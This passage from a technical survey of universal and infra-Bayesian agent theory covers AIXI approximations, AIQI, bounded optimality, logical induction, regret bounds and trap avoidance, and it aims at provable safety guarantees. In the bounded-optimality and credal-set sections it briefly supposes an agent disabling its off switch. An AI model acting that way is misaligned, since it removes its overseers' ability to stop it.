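In 2012, Hutter reported that this one agent had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) by trial and error, without being told the rules. He thought these results had finally silenced critics who called universal AI only a theory. The results were notable then, but the games are small.

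As D and the number of simulations increase, the agent approaches the best policy for a mixture of trees, which is a different ideal from AIXI. Suppose a warning light flashes once, 50 uneventful cycles pass, and the agent must then decide whether to open a valve. If each cycle takes 8 bits and D is 96, the trees' predictions depend only on the last 12 cycles, so they are the same whether or not the light flashed. AIXI's mixture includes programs that store the warning. A larger D would cover this warning, but any fixed D would still exclude one that came early enough.

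A limited number of simulations adds another risk. If opening the valve causes an explosion with probability 1/1000, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of 200 simulations of opening it will include an explosion. A proof that AIXI would leave the valve closed therefore does not show that this agent would, even if its model of the valve is perfect.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has looked for ways to plan with less computation. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of searching for the best ones, then takes the action with the highest value given those predictions. Wyeth and colleagues see it as an extreme case of the common practice of using a learned policy to narrow a search. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, for some universal machines and some computable environments, Self-AIXI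 never converges to AIXI. Self-AIXI is also still an ideal agent rather than a program, because it learns with universal mixtures.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further with AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. AIQI predicts each action's return, which is the discounted sum of the next H rewards, rounded down to one of M levels. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. Each return becomes known only after H cycles, so AIQI learns from returns that are N cycles apart, where N is at least H.

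Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually comes within ε of the best possible and stays there. They assume that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of returns under its own policy, which is possible with a reflective oracle. Lattimore and Hutter had earlier shown that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, achieves this in every computable environment when ε is below 1/4.

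They also tested a program, AIQI-CTW, that predicts the returns with context tree weighting. Its settings are far from those in the theorem. The second column below gives the theorem's requirements for ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and the others give the settings in the three tests.

| Setting | Theorem | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon H | 66 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
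| Period N | At least 104 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Return levels M | At least 1,000 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Lowest exploration rate τ | At most 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The tests fall outside the theorem even with a larger ε, because the theorem requires N to be larger than H for every ε up to 1. Kim and Lee set the two equal, explaining that only the proof needs N to be larger. With nine return levels, the theorem would also need an ε above 1, which guarantees nothing because values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem about AIQI therefore doesn't cover AIQI-CTW, and a theorem about AIXI is even further from covering it.

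Over eight runs in each domain, the program earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. Kim and Lee limited MC-AIXI-CTW to between 40 and 200 simulations per action, and noted that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

AIQI can also behave differently from AIXI when it learns from someone else's actions. Suppose both agents watch a clumsy operator who nearly always falls off a ledge that leads to a large reward. AIQI learns the value of stepping onto the ledge when the operator continues from there, so it avoids the ledge. AIXI learns how the ledge works and can infer that a steadier agent would get across. Kim and Lee construct an environment of this kind in which AIXI's value converges to the optimum and AIQI's does not.

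If a theorem showed that AIXI never takes a certain action, it would not hold for AIQI, even with unlimited computing. AIQI never stops exploring at random, so after every history it takes each available action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions. With τ = 0.001 and four actions, that is at least 1 in 4,000 per cycle. If the action AIXI never takes stays available, AIQI takes it within 10,000 cycles with probability at least about 92 per cent.

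## Specifying a guarantee instead of an agent

Every approach so far specifies an ideal agent that programs fall short of. Another option is to specify a condition that some program can meet exactly. Ordinary refinement then works again, because anything we can prove from the condition alone holds for every program that meets it. It is hard to find a condition weak enough for a program to meet but strong enough to rule out the behaviour we worry about.

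### The best program for a given machine

One such condition keeps the idea of doing as well as possible, but compares only programs that can actually run. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a machine M, the finite set L of programs that fit on it, and a set E of environments with a probability for each. Write V(l, M, E) for the expected utility when M runs program l in an environment drawn from E. A program l* is bounded optimal if

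l* ∈ argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E)

AIXI's definition maximises over actions, as if choosing one took no time. Here the maximum is over programs, and slowness lowers a program's score because the environment carries on while it computes. For example, a chess program that searched every game to the end would lose on time, even though its search would eventually find the best move.

Because L is finite, a best program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which.

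They do solve a smaller problem, in which a machine must sort each letter before the next one arrives. In a simple version, the machine has three procedures for choosing a bin, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected reward of 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the most accurate procedure has an expected reward of 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, because it usually finishes after the next letter arrives. No sequence exceeds 0.25, although the 5-second procedure alone equals it.

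Showing that a program is the best quickly becomes hard. Russell and Subramanian report a proof by John Binder that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries to find the best sequence if it can learn about the letters' arrival times only by querying one probability at a time. They expect strict bounded optimality to be a difficult goal for larger sets of programs. If E is AIXI's mixture, L still has a best member, but running the environment programs gives only rising lower bounds on each candidate's value, so a candidate that is behind after a year of computation may still turn out to be the best.

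Even a proof of bounded optimality would reveal little about what the program does. If the only highest-scoring program for some machine disables its off switch, the specification requires disabling the switch.

Russell and Subramanian respond to the difficulty of proof by relaxing the condition. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine k times faster, its worst-case performance in all sufficiently complex environments is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. In the letter example, their program runs the best choice for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, so it does nothing, runs the 2-second procedure twice, and then runs the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. No program on the original machine ever does better, whatever the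 distribution of deadlines. The guarantee is useful when k is 4 but would mean little if k were enormous.

### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) specifies a condition on beliefs instead of actions. The condition applies to a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "program p halts", before anyone has proved or refuted them. The paper treats the program's probability for a statement φ on day n, Pₙ(φ), as the price in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A theorem prover publishes more theorems as the days pass. A trader has a rule for each day that determines how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices, and it is efficient if the rule for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

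On any day, a trader's holdings have several plausible values, one for each assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems do not yet rule out. The trader exploits the prices if its plausible values over all days have a lower bound but no upper bound, so it can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them.

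For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day. If the prover published the theorem on day 10, the trader would have risked at most $5 and would gain another 50 cents every day from then on, so prices that meet the criterion cannot stay at 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion exactly. On day n, it takes the first n traders on a list of all the efficient ones and makes versions of each with different budgets, scaling down the trades so that no version can lose more than its budget. It then combines these versions into a single trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets. It searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require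 trades to change continuously with prices. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the combined trader never gains more than $1 in total. No trader on the list can therefore make unlimited profits at limited risk, because the combined trader would then make unlimited profits too.

Putnam's argument still applies to this algorithm, so its prices fail to learn some computable sequence. Solomonoff induction must learn every computable sequence, but a logical inductor is allowed to miss some, provided that its prices stay close enough to 1/2 that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits. A computable algorithm can meet the specification because it allows these failures.

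The price of every theorem converges to $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function bounds how long this takes. Suppose a computable function f(φ, ε) gave a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any statement φ is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ has no proof, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. No program can decide provability for a theory that can describe all computations, so f cannot exist.

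Like approximation in the limit, the guarantee doesn't cover any particular day. Arbitrary prices for the first million days could add only a limited amount to any trader's profits, so the sequence of prices would still meet the criterion. An engineer who asks a logical inductor today whether a controller ever opens a valve therefore can't use the criterion to conclude anything about today's answer.

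Garrabrant and colleagues accept much of this. They call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their algorithm with Solomonoff induction, whose basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They hope that designers of practical systems will be able to relate their heuristics to an algorithm known to behave well. The hope is reasonable, but it makes the logical inductor one more ideal to approximate, and someone would again have to show which of its properties the practical system keeps.

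### Regret on two levers

Regret bounds do come with rates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, survey them for bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly among levers with unknown payoffs. Let μᵢ be the average payoff of lever i, μ* the highest of these averages, and Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ the loss from pulling lever i once. If Tᵢ(n) is the number of times the program pulls lever i in its first n pulls, its regret is

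R(n) = n · μ* − E[ Σ μᵢ · Tᵢ(n) ] = Σ Δᵢ · E[Tᵢ(n)], summed over the levers i

(Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this pseudo-regret, because the benchmark is the lever that is best on average and not the one that happened to pay most.)

In the earlier two-lever example, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. The better lever is on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B. Each pull of the worse lever adds 1/2 to the regret, so after n pulls, a program that always pulls left has a regret of 0 in A and n/2 in B.

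The standard solution is the upper confidence bound rule. After trying each lever once, the program always pulls the lever with the highest value of

(average payoff so far) + √(3 ln t / 2T)

where t is the number of the current pull and T is how often the program has pulled that lever. The second term is large for a lever the program has rarely tried, so the program returns to it until the evidence against it is strong. For these two levers, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem gives R(n) ≤ 12 ln n + 3.

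| Pulls | Bound on regret | Bound per pull | Regret of always pulling the worse lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.3 | 0.58 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 113.5 | 0.011 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 168.8 | 0.00017 | 500,000 |

At 100 pulls the bound is useless, because even the worst program has less regret than it allows. At 10,000 it is informative, and we can turn it into the specification that regret after 10,000 pulls must be at most 114 in both A and B. The upper confidence bound rule takes a few lines of code and refines this specification exactly.

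A very different program does too. It pulls each lever 50 times, then pulls only the one that has paid more. Its 50 early pulls of the worse lever add 25 to its expected regret. Settling on the worse lever after that would add another 4,950, but the probability of this is below 0.2 per cent, so its total expected regret is below 35.

"Act as AIXI acts" determines every pull, and with a prior of 2/3 on A, the first must be left. The regret bound limits only total regret, so a program may pull either lever first and may pull the worse lever at any time, as long as it does so no more than 228 times on average. The bound holds in A and in B separately, so it doesn't depend on a prior. It does assume that the true environment is A or B. Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents are meant to weaken that assumption.

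Because of this slack, the bound does not specify which mistakes make up the regret. Nobody can prove from the bound alone that the program will pull the better lever on its 9,000th pull. This matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose the best policy earns 1 in each of 10,000 cycles. A program that harmlessly wastes 100 cycles and is otherwise perfect has a regret of 100. So does a program that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything in the first cycle and is otherwise perfect.

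### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Pulling a lever in a bandit doesn't affect the rewards available later. When actions have lasting effects, low regret may be impossible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, action a earns 1 every time, while taking action b even once leads to a state where every later reward is 0. In the second, a and b are swapped. A program must choose its first action without any evidence of which environment it is in. If it first takes b with probability p, its regret over n cycles is about pn in the first environment and (1 − p)n in the second, so in one of them it is at least about n/2.

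The environment μ defeats one particular program by rewarding only deviations from it. Kosoy's two environments are a more serious obstacle because they defeat every program, and both are as simple as a bandit.

The usual proofs avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment resets from time to time. A less obvious way to avoid it is to measure regret from whatever state the agent has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent stuck in a state of permanently low reward then counts as successful, because no available action is any better. They say this is true of asymptotic optimality, a standard goal in the theory of universal agents. Kim and Lee's theorem about AIQI gives the same kind of guarantee, which would hold even if the agent had entered such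 a state in its first cycle.

The proofs often depend on behaviour that is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret in very general classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Kosoy replies that avoiding traps takes prior knowledge, and that this is a modest requirement because people already have the knowledge for any task a person can do. The challenge is to get it into the algorithm. Kosoy and Plaut et al. both prove regret bounds in environments with traps by letting the agent ask an advisor for help.

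Another reply is to change what regret measures. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and compare products of payoffs instead of sums. A program with a payoff of 0.9999 in every round has a nearly perfect average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is the product of those payoffs, about 0.37.

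A designer can also choose a less ambitious benchmark. In the discussion of *Modeling versus Implementation*, an essay on how theories of agents relate to code, Kosoy considers a program containing a heuristic that nobody can prove anything useful about. One may still be able to prove that, whatever the heuristic suggests, the whole program does no worse than some simple fixed policy, such as doing nothing. A program can always meet this specification, even in an environment full of traps, because doing nothing meets it.

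The specification may still allow reckless programs if it compares only expected rewards. For example, Kosoy's two environments could have a third action, waiting, which earns 0.3 and changes nothing. A program that flips a coin to choose a or b, then repeats that choice forever, averages about 0.5 per cycle in both environments. This is better than waiting, but the program falls into the trap half the time. To exclude it, the designer has to make the trap's reward low enough to outweigh the gains, or separately limit the probability of entering the trap.

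## Infra-Bayesian agents as specifications

The regret bound for the two levers holds only if the true environment is A or B. AIXI avoids this narrow assumption by considering every lower semicomputable environment, but AIXI is uncomputable. A real program must use fewer hypotheses, and the true environment is unlikely to be one of them. The world includes the program's own computer, other machines and people, so predicting it exactly would take far more computation than the program has. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be too large to use.

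A Bayesian agent in this position can become certain of something false. Suppose an agent considers only A and B, pulls the left lever 1,000 times and receives 550 rewards. Neither hypothesis fits, since A predicts about 750 rewards and B about 250. But each reward multiplies the odds of A over B by 3 and each failure divides them by 3, so the odds grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The agent is now practically certain that the right lever, which it has never pulled, gives a reward only a quarter of the time.

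Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. One hypothesis might be that the left lever gives a reward with probability at least 1/2 in every cycle, whatever has happened before, with nothing assumed about the right lever. An environment of any complexity can satisfy this hypothesis.

Such a hypothesis is itself a specification, but of the environment instead of the agent. In Appel and Kosoy's definition, a model M gives each action a a set M(a) of allowed probability distributions over the next percept. An environment θ is consistent with M if

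θ(· | h, a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and action a

An environment refines an infra-Bayesian model in the way a program refines a specification. The environment may do anything the model allows, and its choices may depend on the whole history, including the agent's past actions.

### Credal sets and the worst case

Each M(a) is a credal set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates such sets with the Ellsberg paradox, a puzzle from economics. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown proportion. People usually pay less for a bet that pays $100 on the unknown urn than for the same bet on the known one, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this. If red from the unknown urn has probability 0.4, a bet on red is worth $40, but a bet on black is worth $60, which is more than the $50 that either bet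 is worth on the known urn.

Suppose instead that the probability of red from the unknown urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and that an agent values each bet by its worst case. Both bets on the unknown urn are then worth $40, and both bets on the known urn are worth $50. This worst case is the lower expectation. For a credal set C and a reward f that depends on what happens, it is

E̲(C, f) = min over p in C of E_p[f]

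The maximin policy maximizes the lower expectation of its reward. Requiring C to be closed and convex loses no generality, because adding mixtures and limits of distributions already in the set never changes the minimum.

An infra-Bayesian agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them. For example, it can give several models prior weights and average their lower expectations, taking the minimum only over what the models leave unspecified.

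### Updating on what the agent observes

Updating is harder for an infra-Bayesian agent than for a Bayesian one. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives a reward of 1 without betting. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, then bets on red or black. It receives 1 if the bet is right and 0 otherwise.

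Let q be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has probability 2/3 − q. Before the draw, a plan to bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which could be as low as 1/3. A plan to bet on black is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 whatever q is, so betting on black is the maximin plan.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan, even though the plan already took this possible observation into account.

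The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this reversal by carrying forward the value of the branches that the observation rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the rule in terms of affine measures. An affine measure is a pair (m, c), where m assigns weights to histories and c is a number, zero or positive. It values a reward f at m(f) + c, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards multiplied by their weights. A probability distribution is an affine measure with total weight 1 and c = 0. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others. The update is

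(m, c) → (m · L, c + m((1 − L) · f))

The agent drops the weights on the ruled-out histories and adds to c the reward it would have expected from those histories. It then rescales all the pairs together so that a constant reward of 0 has lower expectation 0 and a constant reward of 1 has lower expectation 1.

Only the urn's two extreme distributions matter. If there are no black balls, the update leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and none on black, and c is 2/3, the value of the yellow branch. If there are no yellow balls, the update leaves 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black, and c is 0. The rescaling doesn't change these values.

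| Bet and update rule | No black balls | No yellow balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Bayes' rule on each distribution | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, Bayes' rule on each distribution | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red, infra-Bayesian rule | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, infra-Bayesian rule | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the agent still bets on black. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule, because subtracting c and rescaling gives the ordinary conditional probabilities.

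Because an infra-Bayesian agent carries value forward, its correct action after "not yellow" depends on a reward in a branch that did not happen. If a yellow ball had paid 0 instead of 1, the agent would have bet on red, since a bet on black could then be worth nothing. An auditor must therefore consider branches that have been ruled out. This is unnecessary for AIXI, because its correct action after a history depends only on the futures that are still possible.

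The specification also has to include the update rule. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) points out that imprecise probability, the wider theory of credal sets, has no single operation that counts as "the" update. Two agents with the same credal set and rewards may bet differently after the same observation if they use different update rules.

### Inclusion as refinement

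A minimum over fewer distributions cannot be lower. If a credal set D lies inside C, then for every reward f,

E̲(D, f) ≥ E̲(C, f)

So any lower bound proved for C also holds for D, and for each single distribution in C. This works for harm as well as reward. Let f be 1 if a policy causes no harm and 0 if it does. If the lower expectation of f is 0.99, the probability of harm is at most 1 per cent in every environment in the model, so we don't need to know which one is the true environment.

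The converse also holds, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that a credal set contains exactly the distributions that satisfy all its lower expectations. So if D gives every reward at least as high a lower expectation as C does, D must lie inside C. D is therefore included in C exactly when it preserves all of C's lower bounds, just as inclusion of behaviours preserves every property of individual runs.

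But the maximin policy itself may change when the set shrinks. Suppose we learn that at least 45 of the 60 uncertain balls in the urn are yellow, so q is at most 1/6. The lower bound of 1/3 for betting on red still holds, and the worst case has improved to 5/6. Betting on black is still worth 2/3, so the maximin agent now bets on red. The refinement preserves the guarantee that betting on black earns at least 2/3, but it is no longer true that the ideal agent bets on black. A theorem that an infra-Bayesian agent never disables its off switch could likewise fail once the agent has a more accurate model.

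Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed the same arithmetic for computer programs that can flip coins and leave some choices open. A program's value is the lowest expected value of a chosen quantity at the end of a run, across all ways of settling the open choices. One program refines another if this lowest value is at least as high for every non-negative quantity. For example, suppose a program leaves open whether to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 or one that lands heads with probability 0.5. A program that always flips a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4 refines it. The guaranteed probability of heads rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and that of tails from 0.5 to 0.6.

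McIver and Morgan's theory leaves choices open in the program, which an implementer may settle in any way, whereas an infra-Bayesian model leaves them open in the environment, which the agent's engineers cannot control. Shrinking a credal set therefore refines the model of the environment, not the agent's code. Even if the urn matches its model, a bug could make the program bet on red, which could earn as little as 1/3.

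A guarantee about running code needs both relations. The true environment must be consistent with the model, which is an assumption about the world that inspecting the code cannot confirm. The program's policy must also be one that the theorem covers, which is ordinary refinement. For instance, if the specification allows every policy with a lower expectation of at least 0.6 in the original urn, a program that bets on black after "not yellow" refines it exactly.

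*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) connects credal sets to domain theory, the mathematics of partial information that computer scientists use to define what programs mean. The paper orders credal sets by reverse inclusion, so a smaller set counts as more information and a single distribution is a maximal element, with no information left to add. It approximates convex credal sets with polytopes, which have finitely many corners. The lowest and highest probabilities of an event over a polytope can be found by checking only its corners.

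One example is a medical test. Between 1 and 5 per cent of patients have a disease, the test detects it with probability 85 to 95 per cent, and it gives a false alarm with probability 1 to 10 per cent. After a positive result, the probability of disease is between 7.9 and 83.3 per cent. Using the midpoints of the three ranges would give 33.6 per cent, without showing how uncertain that number is. If a better study narrows any of the ranges, the interval can only narrow.

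Edalat and colleagues prove that the map from credal sets to such intervals is continuous in the sense of domain theory. If a sequence of larger sets converges to a credal set, their intervals converge to its interval. Each of those intervals contains the right one, so every stage of the calculation gives valid lower and upper bounds. A guard program could use the upper bound on harm to approve an action, which it could not do with the rising approximations to the Solomonoff prior. However, this requires having the larger sets, and nobody has a general method of constructing them for a universal prior.

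### Whether a universal version is computable

A universal infra-Bayesian prior would cover every credal hypothesis that a program can describe, giving less weight to those that need longer programs. No published result appears to place such a prior, or its maximin policy, on the scale that Leike and Hutter used for AIXI.

Credal sets alone don't make universal agents computable. A single environment is a credal set with one member. If every hypothesis has just one member and the weights are the usual ones, the infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian agent with AIXI's mixture, and no program computes its best policy.

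The level may also depend on how programs describe the sets. If a program lists a set's members one by one, the minimum over the members found so far can only fall, so the provisional answers may be too optimistic. For example, after finding environments in which a policy is worth 0.8 and 0.7, the program might find one in which the policy is worth 0.1. If a program instead lists constraints that members must satisfy, each new constraint can only shrink the set, so the minimum can only rise and every provisional answer is a lower bound. With a prior that includes both kinds of description, the estimates could move in either direction.

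The missing probability in AIXI's own hypotheses gives a credal set described by constraints. Wyeth and Hutter take a semimeasure ν and form its core, the set of all probability distributions p that satisfy

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

Where ν has a gap, the core contains every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations. McIver and Morgan treat nontermination in much the same way, since a program's refinements may do anything in place of running forever.

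Wyeth and Hutter show that the lowest expected reward over the core equals the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities aren't additive. They also show that if rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, this lowest value equals the recursive value function, which treats the end of the percepts as death. The two are equal because the worst possible continuation, like death, gives no further reward.

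The list of possible rewards can change which action is better. In the earlier example, where a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, the death interpretation makes the risky action worth only 2/3. But if the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 in every later cycle. This adds another 2/3, so the risky action is worth 4/3 and is better than the safe one. Adding 0 to the list makes the safe action better again, even if the environment never gives that reward.

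Reading the gaps as ignorance also makes the value easier to approximate. As a computer's estimate of ν rises, the constraints tighten, so the core shrinks and the minimum rises. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a policy's value is lower semicomputable if the policy and its environment together generate a lower semicomputable semimeasure and if the agent's utility is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. The highest attainable value is too. Under the death interpretation, lower semicomputability can fail when some rewards are negative.

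The improvement doesn't carry over to AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter's epsilon-optimal policy needs only limit computable values, so Wyeth and Hutter's theorem doesn't make that policy any more computable. Conditioning on a history also often destroys lower semicomputability, as it does for the Solomonoff prior. Wyeth and Hutter do mention that the property could be used to prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of its proof system. They also point out that interpreting the gaps as ignorance does not justify assuming the worst about them.

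### Regret bounds for restricted classes

More is known about narrower classes of models. Appel and Kosoy measure an agent's regret over T rounds against a model M as

T · (highest reward per round that M guarantees) − (agent's lowest expected total reward in any environment consistent with M)

Regret is measured against what an agent could guarantee if it knew M from the start. Suppose M guarantees that the left lever pays 1 with probability at least 1/2. An algorithm with a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds then earns an expected total of at least 4,900 in any environment that satisfies M, however complicated. If several models in the class fit the environment, the bound applies to each of them, so the agent gets nearly the best of their guarantees.

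This weakens realizability without removing it. Some model in the class still has to be true of the environment, and the guarantee is only as strong as that model. For example, suppose the environment has a trap, where one wrong action makes all later rewards 0. A consistent model has to allow for zero reward after every history, so it guarantees no reward, and even an agent that falls into the trap immediately has no regret against it.

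Kosoy proves bounds for problems with linear structure. In one example, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but the split between the two can change from day to day and may depend on the lights. The algorithm can learn the average total, but the model does not specify the split.

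Kosoy's IUCB algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one that guarantees the most reward and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set. Then it discards the hypotheses that no longer fit and picks again. Its regret after N rounds grows at most as √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The bound also grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis space and depends on the geometry of the credal sets. If there is a positive gap between the hypotheses, in a sense Kosoy defines, the regret grows only logarithmically with N.

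The assumptions exclude some models that a safety engineer would want. Kosoy's theorem requires equations, such as a fixed average for the total number of trips. Kosoy found that the regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis is just an inequality on the expected reward, such as "this lever's average reward is at least 0.4". The algorithm generally needs to observe more than its reward.

Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on dimension from the square to the first power. They also cover tasks that take several steps and then restart. For episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and T episodes, their regret bound grows as

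H · √(S³ · A · T)

again up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the average regret per episode falls by a factor of 10 under the new bound and about 4.6 under the old one.

The new bound still takes a lot of data to become useful. If H is 10, S is 20 and A is 4, and we ignore the constant and the logarithms, the bound averages about 1.8 per episode after a million episodes. That is uninformative, because the benchmark is at most 1 per episode. After 100 million episodes, the average falls to about 0.18.

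For finite classes of models, Appel and Kosoy estimate the environment with a prediction market, an idea related to logical induction. Each model has a bettor, which profits if its model is true and the market's odds stray from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than this total, so the odds cannot stray far from a true model for long. The error in each round is a squared distance of at most 1. With 1,000 models, the total error is below 12.3 with probability 99 per cent, however many rounds there are.

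Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the agent's reward. If the true model requires only that a lever pay at least 0.7, then without this bettor the odds could settle on a reward of 0.9, which fits the model. The agent would then expect too much from a lever that actually pays 0.8.

This estimator is computable when there are finitely many models and outcomes. In each round, the full algorithm must also find a distribution over actions that does well against every weighting of the remaining models. Appel and Kosoy don't address computational efficiency, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in the multi-step problem. Kosoy also leaves computational efficiency to later work. Both results give specifications that algorithms provably meet, but neither shows those algorithms can run fast enough to be useful.

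### An implementation from 2026

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one decision to the next.

The program stores its beliefs as a finite list of affine measures, keeping only the corners of the set, since the minimum always occurs at a corner. The update rule is linear, so it creates no new corners. In each cycle, the program calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite grid, chooses the policy with the highest one, draws an action from that policy and updates the list. It can combine hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian would, or without weights, in which case the worst hypothesis determines the value. The list can grow quickly. For example, a weighted combination of 20 hypotheses with two corners each can have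 2²⁰ corners, or about a million.

When Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior in four two-lever problems. They then gave it two levers whose reward probabilities could change every cycle, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of a badly chosen environment did worse in the worst case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is weak, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever.

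They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take an open box containing $1 as well. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. The agent chose correctly both above and below this threshold, but its designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

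In the most informative test, one lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent wasn't told which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 lever also had a trap, a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever was the 0.7 lever and assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

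| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

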